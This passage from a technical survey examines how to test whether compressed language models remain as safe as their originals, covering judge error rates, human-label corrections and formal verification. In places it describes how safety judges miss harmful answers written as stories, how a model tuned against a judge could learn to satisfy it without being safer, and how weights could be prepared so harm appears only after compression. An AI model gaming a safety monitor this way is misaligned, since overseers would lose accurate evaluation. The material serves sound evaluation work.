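Rules for marking ordinary answers are just as fragile. The jump from 23.2% to 56.6% that Singh reports came from a filter that looked for the final answer to a maths problem in a fixed format and rejected "$18" because of the dollar sign. The filter discarded 617 of 1,000 answers, and another program marked 336 of those as correct. In a follow-up on 200 problems, switching filters changed the verdict on 45.5% of them, while quantizing the same model changed it on 28.7% on average. These are maths results from one small model, but they show that the choice of scoring rule can change verdicts more than the compression being tested.

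### Comparing words, meanings or labels

Instead of matching phrases, evaluators can score how similar two answers are, either by counting shared words or by comparing numerical representations of their meaning. They can also test for mutual entailment, where a trained program decides whether each answer logically implies the other. A judge can also label each answer separately as safe or unsafe, or compare both answers and decide whether they are equally safe.

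The table applies three of these methods to invented pairs of answers. In the second pair, the combination of medicines is dangerous.

| Pair of answers | Similar words? | Does each imply the other? | Same safety label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't help with that." / "Sorry, getting into someone else's account isn't something I'll assist with." | Only "with" in common | Only if the program also sees the request | Yes, both safe |
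| "You can take these two medicines together." / "You can't take these two medicines together." | All but one word | No | No, the first is unsafe |
| Two different ways to close a frozen program | Few | No | Yes, both safe |
| "Just keep guessing the password." / Working steps for breaking into the account | Few | No | Yes, both fail to refuse |

Word overlap ranks the first two pairs in the wrong order. Comparing meanings should do better on the first pair, but the two sentences about medicines share a topic and most of their content, so their similarity score may still be high.

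Mutual entailment is stricter than equal safety. Two answers that really imply each other give the same information and should be equally safe. But most pairs of safe answers don't imply each other, so a failed entailment test is weak evidence about safety. Entailment is also hard to apply to instructions, because a sentence like "open the settings menu" is neither true nor false.

Labelling each answer separately tests only the property the evaluator cares about. It also sorts answers into classes, which keeps the results consistent. If answers A and B have the same label, and so do B and C, then A and C must too. Because each answer has its own label, the evaluator can calculate a violation rate for each model and test it against a fixed limit.

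A judge that sees both answers may detect small differences that labelling each answer separately would miss, such as a warning that the compressed model left out. But its verdicts only compare the answers. If it rates 97% of pairs equally safe, the original model could still be refusing every request or complying with every one. The order of the answers can also affect the verdict, so the evaluator should present each pair in both orders and have a person check any pair whose verdicts conflict.

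Pairwise verdicts can be inconsistent. Suppose harm is scored from 0 to 100, and the judge calls two answers equally safe if their scores differ by at most 10. A plain refusal scores 0. Another refusal scores 10 because it mentions that many people choose weak passwords, and a third scores 20 because it adds that they reuse them. If the answers continue in steps of 10, the judge will call every neighbouring pair equally safe, but it won't call the plain refusal and the seventh answer equally safe, because the seventh gives working instructions and scores 60.

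A developer could build such a chain by comparing each new compressed version with the one before it, so the original should be the reference here too. The evaluator also needs a separate safety label for at least one answer in each pair, because two answers can match in safety when both are unsafe.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, points out that both kinds of judge need human-labelled examples to estimate their errors. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used 164 labelled pairs to estimate the errors of a judge that decided whether pairs drawn from reviews of scientific papers were similar. The judge correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones. The study then applied these error rates to 65,704 pairs, including some that compared two human reviews, a kind of pair missing from the labelled set.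 The paper calls the assumption that the rates still hold plausible but untested. Reusing error rates measured on the original model's answers to judge a compressed model's answers involves the same kind of assumption.

### What a safe-or-unsafe label leaves out

A label with only two values doesn't record how serious a violation is. Suppose the original model fails to refuse 3% of requests about breaking into accounts, but in those cases only suggests guessing the password. The compressed model also fails to refuse 3%, but gives steps that work. A test that compares violation rates would find no change.

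The judge could instead grade harm from, say, 0 to 4. Singh points out two problems with such scales. The steps may not be equal, so a margin of "0.2 points" has no agreed meaning. The judge's grades are also noisy, which increases the number of prompts needed. If the judge's errors have variance σ² on each answer and correlation ρ between the two models' answers, the variance of the measured difference is:

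measured variance = true variance + 2 × σ² × (1 − ρ)

If the true variance is 0.4 and the judge's error variance σ² is 0.3 for each answer, uncorrelated errors raise the total variance to 1.0, so the evaluator needs 2.5 times as many prompts. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the total is 0.7. The judge is more likely to make the same mistake on two answers with similar wording, so the number of prompts needed probably grows as compression changes the wording.

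A simpler solution is to use several two-way labels with increasing thresholds, such as "gives any help", "gives help that works" and "gives help that could get somebody killed". Each label has its own violation rate and margin, so the evaluator can set smaller margins for worse harms. In the example above, the first rate would stay at 3% while the second would rise from zero to 3%.

### What a judge's errors do to a comparison

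A judge can make two kinds of error. Its sensitivity is the share of unsafe answers that it labels unsafe, and its specificity is the share of safe answers that it labels safe. If a model's true violation rate is v, the judge labels this share of its answers unsafe:

judged rate = v × sensitivity + (1 − v) × (1 − specificity)

Rearranging gives a form that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) uses:

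judged rate = (1 − specificity) + v × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the judge has the same error rates on both models, subtracting the original's judged rate from the compressed model's removes the first term:

judged difference = true difference × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The factor in brackets is called Youden's J. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, J is 0.85. A true rise from 5% to 8% then appears as a rise from 9.25% to 11.8%, or 2.55 points instead of 3. To test for a true margin of 2 points, the evaluator must use a margin of 1.7 points on the judged rates, which takes about 1.4 times as many prompts at the same churn.

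The judge's errors also add churn. If it wrongly flags 5% of safe answers, independently for the two models, its verdicts will differ on 9.5% of the prompts that both models answered safely. At that level of churn, the formula for a non-inferiority test gives a sample size of about 2,000 prompts for a margin of 1.7 points.

Errors are more damaging when the standard is a fixed limit. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect judge overstates low rates and understates high ones. The judge in this example switches from overstating to understating at a true rate of one third, so it overstates nearly any violation rate that a developer might find acceptable.

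A comparison becomes unreliable if the judge's error rates differ between the two models. For example, its specificity could be 95% on both, but its sensitivity could be 90% on the original's answers and 60% on the compressed model's.

| | True violation rate | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Judged rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5% | 0.05 × 0.90 = 4.5% | 0.95 × 0.05 = 4.75% | 9.25% |
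| Compressed | 8% | 0.08 × 0.60 = 4.8% | 0.92 × 0.05 = 4.6% | 9.4% |

The true rate has risen by three points, but the judged rate has risen by only 0.15. Testing more prompts would measure the judged rate more precisely but would not correct this discrepancy.

For a compressed model with a true violation rate of q, the effect of changing error rates is:

judged difference = true difference × J + q × (change in sensitivity) − (1 − q) × (change in specificity)

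Here J is the judge's value on the original model's answers. Most answers are safe, so a small change in specificity matters as much as a large change in sensitivity. At a true harm rate of 8%, a 30-point fall in sensitivity lowers the measured rate by 2.4 points, and a 2.6-point fall in specificity raises it by about as much.

### Do judges read some styles less accurately?

Compression could plausibly cause both kinds of change. If a judge has learned to associate short, standard refusals with safety, it may wrongly flag longer, less familiar ones, which lowers its specificity. If a compressed model wraps harmful content in more warnings and disclaimers, the judge may miss more violations, which lowers its sensitivity. Kadadekar's data can't show whether either happened, because nobody labelled the answers by hand.

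In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested how style affects four openly available safety judges. They took 100 answers that people had already labelled, half of them unsafe, and had a language model rewrite each one as a bulleted list, a news report or a story. People then labelled the rewritten answers without seeing the judges' labels and agreed with the original labels at least 99% of the time, so the rewriting had almost never changed whether an answer was safe.

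The judges were less consistent, especially with stories. The last column of the table applies their error rates to a hypothetical comparison in which the original model writes ordinary answers with a true violation rate of 5%, and the compressed model writes stories with a true violation rate of 8%.

| Judge | Sensitivity, ordinary → story | Specificity, ordinary → story | How a three-point rise would appear |
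|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 88% → 64% | 78% → 86% | Fall of 7.3 points |
| ShieldGemma | 50% → 30% | 90% → 96% | Fall of 5.9 points |
| Llama Guard 3 | 96% → 98% | 88% → 82% | Rise of 8.2 points |
| WildGuard | 98% → 88% | 88% → 94% | Fall of 3.7 points |

With three of the four judges, the more harmful model would appear safer. Each percentage is based on only 50 answers, so a change of six points is three answers and the exact figures mean little. Putting answers in story form also changes their style much more than rounding a model's weights normally would. Bulleted lists hardly affected the judges' sensitivity, and the news style clearly reduced it only for HarmBench. These judges date from 2024, and newer ones may be less affected by style. Still, the test shows that a judge that is accurate on ordinary answers may not be accurate on answers in another style.

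The judge's prompt affects the result too. Menezes and colleagues cite a study in which changing it shifted the measured rate of harmful answers by up to 24.2 percentage points. They also cite evidence that judges rate refusals on ethical grounds more favourably than people do, which could make a judge too lenient about over-refusal. An evaluator therefore has to use the same judge, prompt and software for both models, and test the judge separately on harmless requests.

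### When two judges agree

Without human labels, researchers often check one judge against another. Kadadekar's main judge was gemma3:12b, a 12-billion-parameter model from Google. Claude Sonnet 4, a larger model from Anthropic, relabelled 11,470 of the answers, and its labels matched the main judge's on 89.9% of them. Agreement was 98.0% on stereotyping questions, 91.1% on refusals of harmful requests, 86.1% on jailbreaks and 73.8% on truthfulness.

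Kadadekar also reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.873, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.866 to 0.881. Kappa adjusts for the agreement that two judges would reach by chance, given how often each uses each label:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

These figures imply a chance agreement of about 20%. When judges agree on 89.9% of answers for a single label with two values, chance agreement must be about 50% or more, which limits kappa to roughly 0.80. The calculation probably treats the labels for refusal, truthfulness and bias as separate categories, which makes agreement look stronger than it would on any one task.

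High agreement is also easy to reach when violations are rare. If two judges each flag 5% of answers but never the same ones, they still agree on 90% of answers, and kappa is slightly below zero.

Even a high kappa for one task would measure agreement, not accuracy. Suppose 60 of 1,000 answers begin with a refusal but then comply, and both judges read only the refusal. They will agree on all 60 answers and mislabel every one. When two judges give opposite labels, exactly one of them is wrong, so disagreement on 10.1% of answers means that their average error rate is at least 5%, but their agreement on the rest sets no upper limit on that rate.

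Singh had language models extract data from published papers in two separate passes and warns against treating the passes as independent. Two sessions of the same model can misread a text in the same way, and the shared mistake then looks like agreement. Kadadekar's judges come from different companies, which makes shared mistakes less likely but doesn't rule them out.

The relabelling is still good evidence for Kadadekar's main finding, because it left all ten classifications unchanged and the losses were too large for ordinary judge errors to explain. It wouldn't be enough to certify a model with a margin of two points. Kadadekar suggests that people check the answers the judges disagree on. They should also check a random sample of the answers the judges agree on, since that is the only way to find mistakes the judges share.

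A judge may also decline to label an answer. Menezes and colleagues found that their judge, a Claude model, refused to score answers to two of the six safety prompts in a chat benchmark, regardless of what the tested model had written. The safety average therefore used four prompts instead of six, and the same thing had happened unnoticed in eight earlier result files.

A learned judge may refuse to label some answers, which can hide harm if the refusals depend on what the answer says. Suppose a compressed model gives 20 unsafe answers in 500, and the judge refuses to label ten of them. Dropping those ten lowers the measured rate of unsafe answers from 4% to about 2%. If the judge skips the same prompts for both models, the comparison is still fair but covers fewer prompts. The evaluator should report how often the judge refused for each model and have people label the answers it skipped.

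### Correcting the judged rates with human labels

If the evaluator knows a judge's error rates, the formula for the judged rate can be solved for the true rate:

true rate = (judged rate − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives an equivalent form for failure rates. In the earlier example, the original's corrected rate is (0.0925 − 0.05)/0.85 = 5%, and the compressed model's is (0.094 − 0.05)/0.55 = 8%. The correction recovers the true rates because it uses separate error rates for each model. Using the original's error rates for both would give the compressed model a rate of 5.2% and hide nearly all the rise.

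Lee and colleagues prove that the correction still works when the share of correct answers differs between the labelled examples and the test set. The proof assumes that the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is correct, not on its wording or which model wrote it. This assumption would let an evaluator label answers once and reuse the error rates for every compressed copy, but it could fail if a copy words its answers differently.

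Fiedler found that using one set of judge error rates to correct the scores of two different models can fail badly. Two judges marked answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from a knowledge test. On mathematics, one judge had a J of 0.64 for Gemma and 0.67 for Qwen, a difference small enough to be chance. On biology, the same judge had a J of 0.18 for Gemma and 0.53 for Qwen. In one case, correcting both models with the same error rates led to a confident result in favour of the wrong model. In simulations with a poor judge and a large difference in J, the shared correction was worse than no correction.

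A compressed model is usually much more like its original than Gemma is like Qwen, so the difference in J should be smaller, but the evaluator still has to measure it. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, with a confidence interval for the difference. An interval that includes zero doesn't prove that sharing is safe, because a small labelled set would produce a wide interval whatever the true difference is.

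The correction also needs many labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check film and product recommendations, and estimated one specificity from only three labels. Three of the four corrected rates that depended on that estimate were negative. Suppose an evaluator in the earlier example had 200 safe and 200 unsafe labelled answers from each model, separate from a test set of 2,000 answers per model. By Lee and colleagues' variance formula, the corrected difference of three points would have a standard error of about 3.4 points, too large to show whether anything had changed. Most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity, so extra labels on safe answers would help most.

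When violations are rare, using the judge to choose which answers people read is more efficient. The following procedure uses the same invented models and requires no assumptions about the judge's error rates.

1. Send 2,000 prompts to both models and have the judge label every answer. It flags 185 of the original's answers and 188 of the compressed model's.
2. Have people read every flagged answer. They confirm 90 violations by the original and 96 by the compressed model.
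3. Have people read a random 400 of the unflagged answers from each model. They find two violations by the original and 14 by the compressed model.
4. Scale up the samples. The original has 1,815 unflagged answers, so 2/400 suggests about nine missed violations. The compressed model has 1,812, so 14/400 suggests about 63.
5. Add the confirmed and estimated violations. The original has about 99 in 2,000, or 5.0%, and the compressed model about 159, or 8.0%.

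The judge flagged almost the same number of answers from each model, so the difference shows up in the sample of unflagged answers. The rise of three points has a standard error of about 1.1 points, even without using the pairing between the models, and its 95% upper bound is about 4.8 points. This requires people to read 1,173 answers. Without a judge, reading the same number of randomly chosen answers would give a standard error of about 1.4 points.

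The readers shouldn't know which model wrote an answer or what the judge decided. The labelling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* displayed the judge's verdict, which the paper acknowledges pulls people towards agreeing with it. The paper's judge also made eight errors in one direction and 16 in the other. These partly cancelled out, so the overall rate was only four points too low. An accurate overall rate can therefore hide many wrong labels, which matters if the evaluator plans to read every newly unsafe answer.

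Fiedler also tested PPI++, which estimates the violation rate or accuracy from a random human-labelled sample, then uses the judge's labels on the full set to make the estimate more precise. Because humans label outputs from the model under test, a judge that behaves differently on another model can't distort the result in the same way. PPI++ stayed reliable in the simulations where the shared correction failed.

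### Compressed judges and judges as targets

Judges are language models, so evaluators compress them too. Kadadekar ran the judge, gemma3:12b, on a laptop graphics processor with 12 GB of memory. The model's weights would take about 24 GB at 16 bits, so it was probably quantized, although the paper doesn't give its precision. Compression could change how a judge classifies disclaimers or unusual refusals, just as it changes how a chat model writes them.

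If compression damages the judge equally for both models' answers, it makes the comparison less sensitive but does not reverse it. If the judge's sensitivity fell from 90% to 80% while its specificity stayed at 95%, an apparent rise of 2.55 points would shrink to 2.25. The evaluator has to measure error rates on the exact compressed judge, because published figures for the 16-bit version may no longer apply. A compressed judge from the same family as the tested model is a greater concern, since the two might share weaknesses.

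The judge becomes even less trustworthy if the developer has used it to choose or train the compressed model. Suppose a developer makes ten copies, each with a true violation rate of 8%. The judge catches between 60% and 90% of a copy's violations, depending on their wording, and wrongly flags 5% of its other answers. The judged rates then range from 9.4% to 11.8%. If the developer released the copy with the lowest judged rate, it would be the one whose violations the judge is worst at detecting. Testing that copy on fresh prompts wouldn't help, because the same judge would miss the same style of violation.

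Training can have a stronger effect. Chen and colleagues repair a compressed model by training it to favour the original model's answers, but a developer could instead train it to favour answers that a judge labels safe. The model could then improve its score by giving less harmful help or by giving the same help in a form that the judge misses. The results for stories show that such forms exist.

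A certifier should therefore use a different judge from the developer's, preferably from another model family, and keep the judge's instructions private until the test is over. People should also label a sample of answers from before and after the tuning. If violations fall sharply according to the developer's judge but not according to the human labels, the model has probably learned to satisfy the judge.

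## Can either claim be proved rather than tested?

Tests on a sample of inputs can miss failures on other inputs. Even if a compressed model refuses thousands of harmful requests, a determined user may still find a wording that gets a harmful response. Someone can also prepare a model's weights so that harmful behaviour appears only after compression, which weakens the evidence from ordinary samples. A proof would cover every input in a stated region, including inputs that nobody thought to test.

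Researchers first developed such proofs for networks far smaller than language models. *ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) notes that developers had only experimental evidence that compressed networks keep their accuracy, and presents a tool for proving that a compressed network's outputs stay close to the original's.

### Close scores or the same choice

A classification network gives each possible class a score and chooses the class with the highest one. Researchers use two main definitions of equivalence for such networks:

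- ε-equivalence: for every input in the region, each of the compressed network's scores differs from the original's by less than ε.
- Top-1 equivalence: for every input in the region, both networks give the highest score to the same class.

Neither ε-equivalence, which requires every score to change by less than ε, nor agreement on the top class implies the other. Take ε = 0.1 and two classes. If the original network's scores are (2.02, 2.00) and the compressed network's are (2.00, 2.02), each score changes by only 0.02, but the networks choose different classes. If the scores are (6, 1) and (9, 1), both networks choose the first class, but its score changes by 3. ε-equivalence guarantees the same choice only where the original's top score leads by at least 2ε, because the top score could fall by almost ε while another rises by almost ε.

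In a language model, the classes are the possible next tokens, so top-1 equivalence means that both models pick the same token under greedy decoding after every text in the region.

### Bounding the difference layer by layer

These proofs cover simple networks in which each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's values and replaces negative results with zero, a step called ReLU.

A verifier can't try every input, so it calculates the range in which each value must lie. Paulsen and colleagues show how much precision this method loses when the verifier analyses two networks separately. Suppose the original computes 2.1x, the compressed network computes 2x, and x lies between −1 and 1. The original's output then lies between −2.1 and 2.1, and the compressed network's output lies between −2 and 2. Because the separate analysis doesn't use the fact that both networks receive the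 same x, it can only show that the difference lies between −4.1 and 4.1. The true difference is 0.1x, which never exceeds 0.1 in size.

A verifier can fix this example by keeping x as a symbol, but the problem returns with ReLU. Since max(0, 2.1x) isn't a straight line, older tools replace it with the range from 0 to 2.1. They replace max(0, 2x) with the range from 0 to 2, so the difference appears to lie between −2 and 2.1.

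Differential verification pairs each neuron with its counterpart in the other network and tracks the difference between them. If the original multiplies a value v by a weight w, and the compressed network multiplies v′ by w′, then:

w × v − w′ × v′ = w × (v − v′) + (w − w′) × v′

The term w × (v − v′) carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and (w − w′) × v′ adds the effect of changing this weight. Both stay small if compression changes the weights only slightly. ReLU can't increase the size of a difference, so the difference in the example stays within 0.1.

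The ranges can still grow too wide over many layers to prove the claim. ReluDiff then tries some sample inputs in case one disproves it. If none does, it splits the input region and analyses each part separately, where fewer neurons switch between zero and positive values. The tool finds a proof, finds a counterexample or runs out of time.

In one test, a small network was compared with a copy whose weights had been rounded to whole numbers. Analysing the two networks separately put the difference between their outputs between −25.76 and 22.93, and ReluDiff's first pass narrowed this range to between −0.53 and 6.81. In another check, ReluDiff proved in less than a second that a network was equivalent to itself. The older tools couldn't prove this, even though one ran for several hours. ReluDiff proved 745 of 842 claims about small networks, while no other tool proved more than 413.

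The same researchers followed it with NeuroDiff. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) reports that both tools express the bounds on each difference as linear functions of the input, which preserves some of the link between the two networks. NeuroDiff's software checks only one output, usually the score of the predicted class, so the claim it checks is narrower than ε-equivalence.

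Teuber and colleagues built a newer tool, VeryDiff, and tested it on pruned networks. For networks that advise pilots how to avoid a collision, it proved 150 of 306 claims of ε-equivalence and found counterexamples to 153. For networks that recognise handwritten digits, it proved 352 of 701 claims, disproved 62, and couldn't decide the other 287 within the two minutes allowed for each. The best competing tool proved 175 of these claims. The digit claims covered only small changes to 100 reference images, or arbitrary changes to a few of their pixels, so the proofs don't extend to every possible image.

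### How hard is the proof?

One input on which two networks choose different classes is enough to disprove top-1 equivalence, and anyone can check it quickly. Proving equivalence means ruling out every such input, which Teuber and colleagues show is coNP-complete for ReLU networks. In the worst case, the time every known method takes grows explosively with the size of the problem, though particular cases can be easy, such as comparing a network with itself. Proving ε-equivalence and proving a property of a single network are also coNP-complete.

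Another practical problem with top-1 equivalence is that tracking differences doesn't help to prove it. Suppose the verifier has shown that compression can change the lead of the original's top score by at most 0.3. If that lead is only 0.1 for some inputs in the region, the bound can't rule out a different choice. In the experiments, tracking differences slowed these proofs down. Top-1 equivalence is also usually false over a large region, since pruning nearly always changes some close decisions.

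Teuber and colleagues therefore propose a weaker claim, δ-top-1 equivalence. Both networks must choose the same class whenever the original gives its choice a probability of at least δ, where δ is at least 0.5. All other classes together then have at most 1 − δ, so the top score must lead every other score by at least:

ln(δ / (1 − δ))

This lead is 2.2 at δ = 0.9 and 4.6 at δ = 0.99, so a change of 0.3 can't reverse it in either case. On small networks that classify particles for the Large Hadron Collider, VeryDiff proved 77 claims of this kind, and a leading general-purpose verifier proved 18. Some of these guarantees were very narrow. For three networks, both tools could prove equivalence only on inputs where the original network was at least 99.99999% confident.

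A similar proof for a language model could cover the requests that the original refuses with high confidence, but not the close calls.

The largest network in the study had three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons each, or about 2.9 million weights. Llama-3.1-8B has roughly 2,700 times as many. Language models also multiply values computed from the text together and feed each chosen token back in as input, and this analysis of ReLU networks covers neither operation. These are older results and don't set a limit on what later tools can do.

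Even a completed proof may not apply to the program that users run. Teuber and colleagues excluded a set of quantized networks used in earlier evaluations because neither their tool nor the competing ones soundly accounted for rounding errors in computer arithmetic. These errors can change a language model's choice between two nearly tied tokens.

### Is a safety property easier to prove?

A safety property is a weaker claim than full behavioural equivalence, so it can hold for a compressed model that is not equivalent to the original. In that case, a verifier might prove the safety property but could not prove equivalence, because it can only prove true claims.

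Proving a chosen safety property isn't necessarily easier than proving equivalence. In the worst case, proving a property of one ReLU network is as hard as proving that two are equivalent. If the networks are similar, the difference between them may be easier to bound than the compressed network's own outputs. For example, if the original's output is already proved never to exceed 10, and a verifier shows that compression changes it by at most 0.1, the compressed network's output can't exceed 10.1. Comparing the networks also avoids having to define an error, as in differential assertion checking.

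A direct proof of safety needs a formal definition of harm. For a network with numerical outputs, a property can be as simple as "this output stays below 15", but no such inequality expresses "gives no usable help with breaking into an account". The set of inputs the proof must cover is also difficult to define. A proof could cover all ten-token prompts (about 10⁴⁷ with a vocabulary of 50,000), but requests for help with a break-in are identified by their meaning. Teuber and colleagues call the problem of specifying what a network should do "at most partially solved" and consider equivalence comparatively easy to specify.

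One way to define harm formally is to put a judge network in the specification. The verifier would treat the compressed model and the judge as one program, then try to prove that, for every prompt in the region, the judge labels the model's greedy answer safe. A successful proof would establish how the judge labels the answers, not whether they are harmful. Working instructions for causing harm, written as a story, could satisfy the specification if the judge labelled them safe.

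Even when a judge's error rates are known, proving that it flags none of a compressed model's answers doesn't show how many are harmful. Suppose the judge caught 90% of harmful answers in earlier tests. Any harmful answers from the compressed model would be ones the judge misses, so their number can't be estimated from the 90% figure. People would still have to read a sample of the answers to estimate it.

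Such a proof would still rule out every failure that the judge can recognise, even on prompts an attacker had searched for. But the claim that the model is harmless would again depend partly on a sample.

### Certificates for parts of language models

More recent work proves narrower statements about language models. *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models* (Eamaz and Soltanalian, 2026) uses "certificate" to mean a mathematical guarantee, under stated assumptions, about a model's average loss or about which of its outputs stay the same. Some of these certificates cover every item on a finite list. Others use a random sample to put an upper bound on the chance of a change on new text.

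Their largest exact result concerns GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million parameters. They replaced its output layer, which scores each token, with one whose 38.6 million weights differ only in sign. They then identified 50,623 weights whose signs can be flipped in any combination without changing the highest-scoring token for any of 23,735 short passages from Wikipedia.

Nobody could test all 2⁵⁰⁶²³ combinations, so the proof adds up the most that the permitted flips could lower the winning token's score and the most they could raise a rival's. If the winner leads by 1.0, and the flips can lower its score by at most 0.4 and raise the rival's by at most 0.3, no combination can change the result. For comparison, Eamaz and Soltanalian chose two other groups of 50,623 weights each, using only the size of the values the weights multiply. They tried 16,384 patterns of flips on each group,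 and every pattern changed at least one prediction.

This is a proof of top-1 equivalence, but only between the modified GPT-2 and its edited versions on that list. The modified model predicted the wrong next token for 82.8% of the passages. The flips can also change token probabilities without changing which token ranks first.

The guarantee can fail when the rest of the model changes. Language models cache intermediate results, called keys and values, for text they have already read. When both were stored at 8 bits, all 50,623 flips remained safe. When Eamaz and Soltanalian reduced the values to 4 bits, 14 passages had at least one permitted flip that changed the prediction. The count was 18 when they repeated the check in a different computing environment.

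This proof method is useful when one certificate has to cover many possible versions of the compressed file. An evaluator with one file and a finite list of prompts doesn't need it, because running both models on the whole list shows whether their greedy answers match on that machine.

A compressed model that exactly matches the original on a list of prompts may still differ on other text. In another experiment, Eamaz and Soltanalian tested 256 combinations of precision for the weights, activations, keys and values in three tiny language models with about 11,000 parameters each. For one model, 29 combinations produced the same four characters as the 16-bit version after each of 256 prompts. On 97 of 8,192 new prompts, at least one of those 29 gave a different continuation. Across the three models, the upper bounds on the chance of such a change were between 1.5% and 1.9%, above the 1% limit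 set in advance.

The statistical certificates for larger models have tighter bounds but cover smaller changes. For OLMoE-1B-7B, the permitted edits affect 27,550 weights in the output layer. With an 8-bit cache, at least one edit changed a prediction after four of 8,192 randomly drawn passages, which gives an upper bound of 0.217% on the failure rate. For SmolLM2-1.7B, no passage failed and the bound was 0.121%. This is higher than the 0.037% given by the usual 3/n rule because the experiment divides its allowed error among 168 bounds so that they can all hold together.

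These bounds compare each edited model with the same model before the edits, when its cache was already compressed, so they limit only the small additional change from the edits. They don't cover the larger change from compression itself. In OLMoE, storing the cache at 8 bits changed about 2.2% of next-token predictions, and lowering the values to 4 bits changed 5.4%.

One experiment does use the original GPT-2 as the standard. Eamaz and Soltanalian replaced the weights in part of three of its 12 blocks with weights that differ only in sign, then measured how much less probability the model gave to the token that came next. From 4,096 randomly drawn passages, they showed that the average increase in loss was at most 0.60 nats per token for their best version. The calculation caps each token's loss at 10 nats and ignores tokens on which the compressed model did better, so gains on some tokens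 can't offset losses on others. The guarantee is relative to the original model and covers predicting Wikipedia text, not refusing harmful requests.

The paper also bounds the loss of complete language models, but only for models with about 9,000 to 11,000 parameters. Its smallest examples are toy networks with 125 possible inputs, and it states that the bounds for these provide no whole-model guarantee for a language model. Using this approach to certify that a full-size chat model refuses harmful requests would require a declared set of those requests, a comparison with the uncompressed original and a check that covers whole answers.
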